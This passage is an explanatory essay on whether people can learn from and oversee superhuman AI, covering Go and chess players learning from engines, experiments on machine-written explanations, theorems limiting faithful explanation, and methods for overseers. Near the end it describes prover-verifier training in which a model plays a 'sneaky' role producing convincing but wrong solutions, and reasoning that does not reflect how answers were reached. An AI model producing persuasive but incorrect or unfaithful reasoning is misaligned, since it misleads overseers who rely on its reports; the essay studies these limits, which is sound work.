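Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in a game to produce a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before the superhuman programs appeared, novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.1 points and the others by 0.6.

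Players might have achieved all this by copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that since 2017 human moves have matched those of such a program much more often. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for improvement where copying would be difficult:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left every recorded sequence, but moves 21 to 50 also improved.
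- Players got better at replying when an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred moves.
- The rise in novelty remained after they added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the earlier records.

These results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They don't rule out all copying, because Go players also memorise short corner sequences, which can be useful even when the whole-board position is new. The study also can't show whether players could explain their better moves.

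The improvement among Go players after 2016 doesn't by itself prove that the new programs caused it, but Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment that supports this explanation. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Chess has no similar jump. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from neural-network engines. Yet Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. One possible reason for the lack of a jump is that chess professionals had already been learning from superhuman engines for more than a decade, while Go professionals had never had a program stronger than themselves.

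People have also closed only a little of the gap with machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Differences in Elo rating are used to predict results, and with a difference this large, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against the program. Some of the gap comes from the program's ability to calculate more positions, so not all of it is knowledge that people failed to learn.

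### A strategy that outlasted the machines

Historical records can't show what people would have discovered without AI. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people. Each player made ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and 400 points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, while one who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650.

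Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the better strategy in a few minutes of training. People in later generations used average scores to choose a player from the previous generation to watch, and then played networks they hadn't seen before.

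Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people in every later generation used it, although the machines had played only in the first. In the other six, it appeared for a while and then died out. About 30% to 50% of the people in the later generations of mixed populations described the strategy in writing, even though nobody had explained it to them.

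So an idea can be very hard to find but easy to learn. But the experiment favoured teaching, because its designers chose a strategy that fits in one sentence: accept early losses to reach larger rewards. In pilot studies, people couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves.

### Explanations that lower people's scores

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, found a similar difference with written rules. Their program used inductive logic programming, which learns rules in a logical language that people can read. Participants couldn't work out one relation from examples but could apply the program's definition of it correctly.

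A correct rule can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands so that participants wouldn't recognise it. Of the 58 people in the main comparison, half saw only which moves were right. The other half also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned. These rules refer to pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.

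| Moves needed to win | The program's rule | Effect of explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Complete a line | No clear difference |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Higher scores than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can win in two | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a *cognitive window*. A rule helps only if it is simple enough to learn and saves enough work when someone uses it.

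The first condition limits how many possible rules a learner has to search through. A learned program consists of clauses, each stating one condition or step. If there are m templates for a clause, p basic concepts, and at most j conditions in each clause, the number of possible programs with n clauses is

m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

For the island game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million, and seven, the number in the rule for winning in three moves, allow about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit from what participants wrote about their strategies, and put it at two clauses for the online participants and four for a small group of students.

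The second condition compares the effort of applying a rule with the effort of solving the problem using only the most basic concepts. Ai and colleagues measure effort by counting the symbols at every step, a method they adapt from Kolmogorov complexity. The rule "complete a line" saves no effort, because anyone who knows how to win would look for that move anyway. Counting pairs saves effort because a player no longer has to imagine every reply.

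The evidence for exact limits is weak. Ai and colleagues estimated them from the same experiments they used to confirm the theory, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. The seven-clause rule was too much to absorb in a short session, but people must be able to learn it eventually, since many master noughts and crosses.

Better teaching might therefore widen the window of what people can learn. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people did better when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity, and some rediscovered efficient sorting methods that divide the problem into smaller ones. A failed lesson is therefore poor evidence that the concept can't be taught. Ai and colleagues leave open how to test whether something is impossible to explain, but note that finding such a case would reveal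 a limit on scientific explanation.

### Explanations written by AI

People wrote the explanation templates in these trials, which would be impractical for thousands of machine discoveries. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the writing in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. The researchers taught people to find a fault with as few tests as possible by choosing tests that split the remaining possibilities evenly. If one of eight parts in a row is broken, a test in the middle always narrows the fault to four parts, but a test after the first part may leave seven.

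Participants learned the method on electrical circuits and then had to use it on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied alone, 62 read explanations from language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task.

Three language models, including the two that wrote the machine-written explanations, had rated those explanations above the kind of hand-written templates that helped people in earlier trials. A high rating for clarity or depth therefore doesn't show that an explanation teaches anything. Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, the experts' explanations raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with studying alone, while the machine-written ones made no difference. But this was an exploratory analysis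 of a small subgroup, and the models are now well over a year old.

An explanation that people remember can still mislead them in a new setting. *Transferable XAI* (2026) warns that people may misunderstand one AI system by relying too heavily on explanations of another.

AI can teach familiar material in ways that help pupils with what they study next. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomised trial in UK classrooms, measured how pupils did on a unit after receiving help with the previous one. The analysis gives a 93.6% probability that LearnLM, an AI tutor from Google, improved these results more than human tutors alone, and both did better than fixed hints. But the pupils were learning school mathematics, which teachers have long known how to explain. A tutor for a new machine discovery would not have such explanations to use.

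## Limits and trials in explaining neural networks

Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas but did not explain the whole network, which is harder. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but there may be billions of them, and nobody can tell from the list what the network will do. Recent theorems limit how much shorter than that list a complete explanation can be. Other researchers conjecture that every sufficiently surprising fact about a network has a reason, and a few have tested how fully very small networks can be explained.

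### What a simpler explanation gets wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates it. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f for every input. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, f and g give different outputs for at least one input if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where the constant c depends only on the choice of universal computer. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g).

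The theorem guarantees only one wrong output. Suppose a model's input is 100 bits long, and the model follows a simple rule unless the input is one random password. An explanation that gives the rule but not the password is about 100 bits too short, and it is wrong for one input in 10^30. Most users could ignore this error, but it would be serious if an attacker knew the password.

Rao claims much larger errors for functions that give a random yes or no for each input, saying that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is almost certainly wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That can't be right, because an explanation could list 90% of the answers, guess the rest, and be wrong only about 5% of the time. Rao's argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, but networks aren't trained to give random answers.

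An explanation can be much simpler if it covers only inputs close to a chosen one. If a model's output changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, a single number, the output at the chosen input, is accurate to within 0.1 for every input up to 0.05 away. Rao argues that larger regions need only slightly longer explanations, but the calculated length omits the values that Rao's program has to return for each part of the region.

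### Four goals that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take into account how well the model performs. They prove that four conditions can't all hold at once:

- The task is complex.
- The model performs well.
- The explanation is short enough for people to interpret.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes.

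They measure performance by the model's surprise at the right answer, −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer y for the input x. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/8 means 3 bits of surprise. They measure the complexity of the task by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. If a completely faithful explanation takes ℓ bits, then

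−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

In words, the surprise plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the right answer, apart from a small logarithmic term and a constant c that is the same for every model. The same bound holds for averages over many inputs. The bound holds because anyone with the explanation can calculate Q and use it to encode the right answer in about as many bits as the model's surprise. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest such program.

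For one short answer the inequality requires very little, since C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. But we can treat a long exam as a single input. Suppose an exam has a million unrelated factual questions, each with 1,024 equally plausible answers. Each right answer takes 10 bits to specify, so all of them together have a complexity of about 10 million bits. If we ignore the logarithmic term and the constant, the limits are:

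| Probability the model gives each right answer | Total surprise | Minimum length of a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 10 million bits | None |
| 1/32 | 5 million bits | 5 million bits |
| 1/2 | 1 million bits | 9 million bits |
| 1 | None | 10 million bits |

The first model only guesses, so a few words explain it. The 9 million bits for the third model are equivalent to about 1.3 million characters of plain text, which would take about 20 hours to read at the 238 words a minute that Suzuki and Wang cite.

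Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the behaviour that matters for their purpose. Another option is to use a simpler surrogate model, which performs worse but may have a complete explanation. The theorem doesn't cover explanations that are almost faithful.

It also can't show whether a real task is complex enough for the conflict to arise, because nobody can compute C. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program could write good text, since programs wrote poorly until language models became very large.

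### Whether length is a fair test

Suzuki and Wang argue that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, because people can't interpret what they can't finish reading. They don't otherwise define interpretability. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year.

One objection is that a long explanation can be easy to follow if it is regular, like a million repetitions of "01". Suzuki and Wang answer that a regular text also has a short description, which would serve as a short explanation. If the theorem rules out every short explanation, it rules out the long, regular ones too.

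People rarely have to read a whole explanation, though this answer is good when they do. An explanation of the exam model might be a page on how it finds an answer, followed by a huge list of facts. It would fail the length test, but a person could understand how the model works from the first page and look up whichever fact a decision depended on, as they would in an encyclopedia.

A short explanation can also be useless. AlphaZero trained only on games against itself, so if someone could reproduce that training exactly, the rules of chess, the training program and the starting value for its random numbers would determine every weight in the network. These would fit in a small file, so neither theorem rules out a short and completely faithful explanation of AlphaZero. But a player couldn't learn from the file why AlphaZero chooses one move over another, and using it would mean repeating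 the training. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they ignore running time. Their limit therefore matters most for models trained on a lot of outside information, such as language models, and much less for a model trained from only a few rules.

### Coincidences and reasons

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for instance, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even if they couldn't prove it.

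In 2025 Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of making AI systems safe, published a precise version of Gowers's idea in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

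If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about a thousand of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about one in 10^445. Yet some circuits never map such an input to such an output. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and that meets two conditions:

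- For every circuit with the property, some short piece of advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Here "fast" and "short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. The advice is supposed to point out the structure that makes the coincidence possible, but it doesn't have to be a proof. A circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the others with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property. The program therefore has to accept circuits with this structure, although most of them lack the property.

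This tolerance for mistakes is essential. If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that some proof system has a short proof of every propositional formula that is true for all values of its variables. Most theorists, and ARC, think this is false. Hilton, also at ARC, explains that the program's task is much easier at 99%, because it only has to detect some structure that could produce the property, and nearly all random circuits have none.

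Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. ARC acknowledges in *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The computer scientist Glauber De Bona also leans toward thinking it false in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), but he points out that a disproof should be very hard to find because it would prove that P does not equal NP. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, ZFC can't prove it, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having the property by chance.

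One reader objected that, if Wolfram is right about irreducibility, some facts are true for no reason, such as the fact that a certain automaton stops after exactly 100 steps. ARC replied that it expects reasons only for coincidences that wouldn't happen anywhere by chance. If each of the 1,024 possibilities that ten bits can specify has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen, and those need no reason. This reply answers the automaton example, but it doesn't address the possibility that large circuits have the property without any structure that short advice could describe. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small circuits with the property, the structure responsible was obvious. That is some evidence for the conjecture, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find.

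The conjecture is compatible with the theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang, because the advice explains one property of a circuit rather than all its outputs, and can be longer than the circuit. The Alignment Research Center also says that it isn't looking for explanations that people can understand. The conjecture conflicts, however, with the view that outrageous coincidences can happen for no reason, and nobody has settled that disagreement.

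### Proofs about a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues measured how understanding a network affects the length of proofs about it. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, and then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

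We can prove such a figure without understanding the network by running it on every possible list. If a list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, lists to try. But the network puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies it. We can use this fact to write a proof that checks three numbers at a time, which leaves only 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations.

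Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and checked that their approach carried over to networks trained from 151 different random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the network worked, but they tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network had. A more faithful account of the mechanism brought the guaranteed accuracy closer to the real one.

The main obstacle was that the weights also contain small irregularities with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of these at every step, and the resulting errors add up. If 100 errors can each be as large as 0.01, their total can reach 1. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be 0.1 or less, but a proof can't assume this.

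These short proofs are consistent with the theorems. A one-line rule gives the right answer for every list, so the task has almost no complexity, and Suzuki and Wang's inequality allows a perfect model to have a short, faithful explanation. If a trained network makes a few mistakes, "it picks the largest number" is wrong for those lists, but a proof can establish that the network is right 95% of the time without identifying them. The experiment therefore shows that people can explain a network's accuracy without explaining every output, at least for a task they already understand. It doesn't show that this is possible for a language model, whose task has no one-line rule.

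### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get around the problem of irregular weights by estimating what networks do instead of proving it. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network should have an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same length of time.

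ARC's algorithm has to deduce its estimate of a network's average output from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 for each of 100 random inputs. Someone relying on the sample would estimate that the average output is close to 1. The algorithm isn't allowed to make that estimate unless the explanation gives a reason to think that untried inputs would also produce 1.

This could help most with rare failures. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is one in 10^18. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all.

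By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an algorithm for networks with random weights that was competitive with sampling in tests, and a sketch of a proof that it always would be. ARC had also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained. It has since started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. Both kinds of network are still far from the large trained models in use, and random networks haven't learned anything that needs explaining.

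ARC allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. According to a reply in the discussion of the no-coincidence conjecture, an explanation of a language model would also have to contain many facts, such as that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama". This fits Suzuki and Wang's theorem that a faithful explanation of a model containing a lot of knowledge has to include that knowledge.

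The permitted length of an explanation matters because an estimate of a rare failure can depend on a single detail. If one hidden password triggered all three conditions, they would no longer be independent, and the chance of disaster might be one in a million instead of one in 10^18. An explanation as large as the network has room to include the password, but a human-sized one might omit it and still be right about almost everything else.

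## Whether overseers can always be given a distilled explanation

Omissions like the hidden password matter most to an overseer, the person who has to approve or reject what an AI recommends. The pessimistic view of the overseer's position is a short argument:

1. An overseer can absorb only so much before a decision is due.
2. Some correct results from superhuman systems have no explanation within that limit.
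3. Overseers will therefore sometimes have to trust a result they can't follow, delay the decision, or refuse a result that is right.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 could mean that no such explanation exists, or only that nobody can produce one before the deadline. The conclusion needs only the weaker claim, since an explanation next year doesn't help someone who has to decide this week. The weaker claim also has clear examples, such as the Riemann proof, for which nobody could have given an official a human-sized explanation in the fortnight after its release. The stronger claim matters in the long run, because if it is false, people can eventually understand every result they now take on trust.

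### Arguments that some explanations cannot exist

Yampolskiy (2019) defends the stronger claim in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, using two definitions. *Unexplainability* means no explanation of certain AI decisions is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

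His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and their weights would be accurate but useless. Naming only the two most important would make the explanation readable, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

Another option is to tell the applicant, "We would have approved the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher." This explanation is short, and the lender can confirm it by running the network again. It answers the applicant's question exactly, but it doesn't show how the network treats anyone else.

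Yampolskiy also argues that we can encode any decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a whole number, and that some whole numbers have no shorter description. But this shows only that incompressible combinations exist, not that a real AI system produces one. He adds that an AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but that these wouldn't always be the best ones. This is a real drawback, though its size depends on how much better the unexplained option is.

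His case for incomprehensibility rests on human limits. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and he expects any concept that requires an IQ above 250 to be out of reach, since nobody has ever scored that high. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, a shorter version of his paper in Mind Matters, concludes that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". That is too strong, as one of his own examples shows. A chess program justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves, and a good player can follow the whole explanation if the opponent has few choices along the way.

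The economist Robin Hanson makes a different argument in *Irreducible Detail*. He holds that some of our best theories imply limits on what any simple, general theory could predict:

- *Thermodynamics.* Learning the exact state of a system has a high physical cost.
- *Finance.* Predicting the price of a particular asset would be so profitable that gaining the ability must usually cost more than it earns.
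- *Cryptography.* There are so many possible codes that no general method could break them all.
- *Innovation and ecosystems.* The details depend on a great many other details, which someone would have to know first.

He thinks intelligence is similar, because it comes mainly from having many tools that each work in a limited range of cases. He uses this to argue that no single discovery will let a small AI project suddenly overtake the world.

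Hanson's limits apply to prediction, and explaining something afterwards can be much easier. For example, a code may take years to break, but anyone with the key can see how a message was encoded. His point about intelligence is more troubling for overseers, because if an AI makes a good decision by combining thousands of small facts, a complete explanation may have to list most of them.

### People as universal explainers

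The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can explain anything that any other mind can explain. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reasons that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other. On this view, a human brain can think whatever an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

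In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that some concepts are as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch argues that if understanding such a concept required special brain tissue, that tissue would only be processing signals. An artificial device could compute the same signals, and a person connected to it would gain the missing ability.

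Deutsch also distinguishes explanation from prediction, as he tells Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. So even if nobody can predict a process without running it, people may still be able to explain the features they care about.

The history of proofs supports him. New definitions cut the proof of Boolos's inference to less than a page and helped Luke Sernau shorten the Riemann proof within five days.

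Participants in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. One writes that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably compute a huge value of the Ackermann function, a relative of the function in Boolos's inference, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another accepts that he could come to understand anything if his brain were gradually improved, but says his future self couldn't come back and explain it to his present self, any more than he could explain advanced physics to himself as a small child.

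This second objection matters more for oversight because Deutsch's argument is about what people could come to understand, while an overseer has to decide with the brain and training they have now. Deutsch grants that speed matters, since some route-planning problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also mentions a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. The friend's brain is capable of learning the language, but he couldn't work as an interpreter tomorrow.

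Even if an explanation can always be found "given time", overseers therefore may not have it before they must decide. Sernau's five days might be soon enough for some decisions, but mathematicians have waited fifty years for an explanation of the four-colour theorem, and nobody could have known in advance which would come quickly. Deutsch may still be right that there is no explanation people can never find. If so, they have good reason to keep looking after they act, and to prefer decisions they can reverse.

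### Three ways to manage with less

Overseers can ask for an explanation of only what bears on the decision. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that people do this all the time. A child asked why he ate his brother's dessert might say, "Because he stole a sausage from me first!" That is enough without an account of the child's brain, because the question was whether he had an excuse. Sarkar argues that people can absorb only a limited amount of information from an explanation, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. This does little harm as long as the part that matters stays small.

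Another approach is to split a result into parts and have different people check them. This works well for formal proofs, where each step is right or wrong regardless of who reads it, but less reliably for ordinary arguments. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

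Checking a random sample of the parts helps only if errors are common. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule whose organiser checks randomly chosen requirements for conflicts. If there are 200 requirements and one is violated, the organiser has to check 190 for a 95% chance of finding it. If 20 are violated, 27 checks are enough.

Weak points in AI-written arguments may also be hard to spot. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), referees graded 39 AI solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. They often found that routine steps were worked out meticulously while the hardest ones got little detail. Some solutions cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. If reviewers divided such a text equally by length, most of them would be checking the easy parts.

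Finally, overseers can accept a verified result without understanding it, as mathematicians can now do with the Riemann hypothesis. This needs a precise claim and a reliable checker.

All three approaches run into trouble when the goal is informal. Suppose an AI recommends a new way of running a city's traffic lights and says that the policy is safe:

- *Explaining what matters.* The explanation covers collisions but leaves out ambulances, which now take longer to reach patients. Someone has to think of ambulances before asking about them.
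- *Splitting the work.* One expert approves the collision figures and another approves the ambulance times, both assuming that drivers keep to their usual routes. Drivers change their routes, and both experts turn out to be wrong.
- *Verifying.* A program proves that two conflicting lights are never green at once. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't cover drivers who ignore red lights.

Protocols such as debate can reduce the number of judgements people have to make, but they can't define "safe". *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the similar example of deciding from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken.

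### A reactor design that nobody can simulate faster

Suppose an AI recommends a reactor design and supports it with a simulation. In the simulation, the hottest fuel reaches 1,050 °C if the pumps fail, which is below the limit of 1,200 °C. Each run takes an hour on a large computer, and nobody knows a shorter way to get the figure.

The overseer can still learn a lot without understanding the simulation. Suppose the core gives off at most 6 megawatts of heat after shutdown and sits in 1,000 tonnes of water at 40 °C. Heating that much water to 100 °C takes about 250 billion joules, so its average temperature would need at least about eleven and a half hours to get there. An engineer can check this on one page. The bound holds even if the simulation is wrong, provided the figures for heat and water are right.

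Inspectors can also use the simulation to find out which inputs matter most on their own. If 20 inputs are uncertain, they need one normal run and 20 more, each with a single input changed. If slightly narrower gaps between the fuel rods raise the temperature by 90 °C, while slightly warmer water raises it by only 5 °C, inspectors know to measure the gaps carefully.

The overseer can also vary all the inputs at random. If fewer than 95% of such variations kept the fuel below the limit, there would be less than a 5% chance that 59 random runs all did.

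| Question | Cheap check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How soon could the water boil? | One page of arithmetic | Whether one fuel rod overheats first |
| Which inputs matter most? | 21 runs | What happens when several change together |
| Do ordinary variations break the limit? | 59 random runs | Whether rare ones do |
| Is a particular accident dangerous? | One run | Accidents that nobody has thought of |

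The remaining questions are much harder to answer. Setting each of the 20 inputs to either a high or a low value gives over a million combinations. Using random runs alone, engineers would need about three million runs without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in a million, which would take more than 300 years on one computer. No number of runs can show that the simulation includes all the relevant physics, because every run makes the same assumptions. Engineers would need experiments on real equipment to check that. They might also never learn why this design works better than similar ones.

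But instead of accepting or rejecting the whole recommendation, the overseer could have the operator run the reactor at half power. That would roughly halve the heat after shutdown and double the minimum time before the water could boil. The operator would generate less electricity, but the decision would depend less on the part that nobody can explain.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

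AI systems are hard to follow partly because of how developers train them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a language model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

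Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model against a much smaller one, in repeated rounds:

1. The small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for convincing but incorrect solutions.
3. The verifier trains again from scratch, this time with the new sneaky solutions among its examples.

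Over the rounds, people also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. But the model that wrote them was less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

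Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the rewritten ones 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the single model couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

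Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of task. To test whether a model's written reasoning was complete, they removed the final answer and asked another model to work it out, with and without seeing the question. If the two answers matched, the reasoning was probably clear enough to stand alone. Rewarding only correct answers made reasoning worse by this measure on 17 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks, cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the trained model's answer, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. Adding a reward for reasoning that was clear and influenced the answer improved both measures and matched the accuracy of rewarding only correct answers.

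The tax may therefore be avoidable, at least for small models and problems with known answers. Larger models show a mixed pattern. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of about 84,000 reasoning records from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weaker models could then reach the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 ranked eleventh on this measure, but one of the next most accurate ranked first. Overall, accuracy was modestly and negatively correlated with usefulness to weaker readers (−0.39). The readers were small language models, so people might rank the records differently.

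All this training relies on problems whose answers the developers already know. Nobody has an answer key for "this policy is safe", and a model rewarded for convincing people in that setting might learn the sneaky role. A checkable solution also needn't describe how the model reached its answer. That doesn't matter for a proof, which a reader can judge by its steps alone, but when a recommendation is based on experience, the reader may want to know what the model relied on.

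### Rules for incomplete explanations

Suzuki and Wang advise industry and public institutions to design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Their theorem supports this assumption for complex tasks, but it rules out only completely faithful explanations, so it does not excuse developers from giving partial ones.

A rule requiring full explanations would tend to ban useful systems or encourage false claims of completeness. Regulators could instead ask developers to state which question an explanation answers and what it leaves out. Someone other than the developer could then test the explanation's predictions on new cases. Regulators should treat a developer's claim that no explanation exists as unproven. The developer can still provide bounds, sensitivities and known failures, as in the reactor example.

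Requiring an explanation can also backfire. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which language models' explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. An explanation that an overseer can't test may be worse than none, because it makes the overseer more confident without providing more evidence.

How much explanation overseers demand should depend on the stakes. Sarkar notes that people rarely want explanations from everyday tools such as film recommendations, and that producing them takes labour and computing. He expects customers to prefer cheaper or better-performing models to more explainable ones, so developers may not provide explanations unless someone requires them. An overseer can reasonably trust a system with a good record and watch the results if mistakes are easy to reverse. Delaying or limiting approval is easier to justify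 when they aren't, as with a reactor, even though it will sometimes mean losing the benefits of a safe design.
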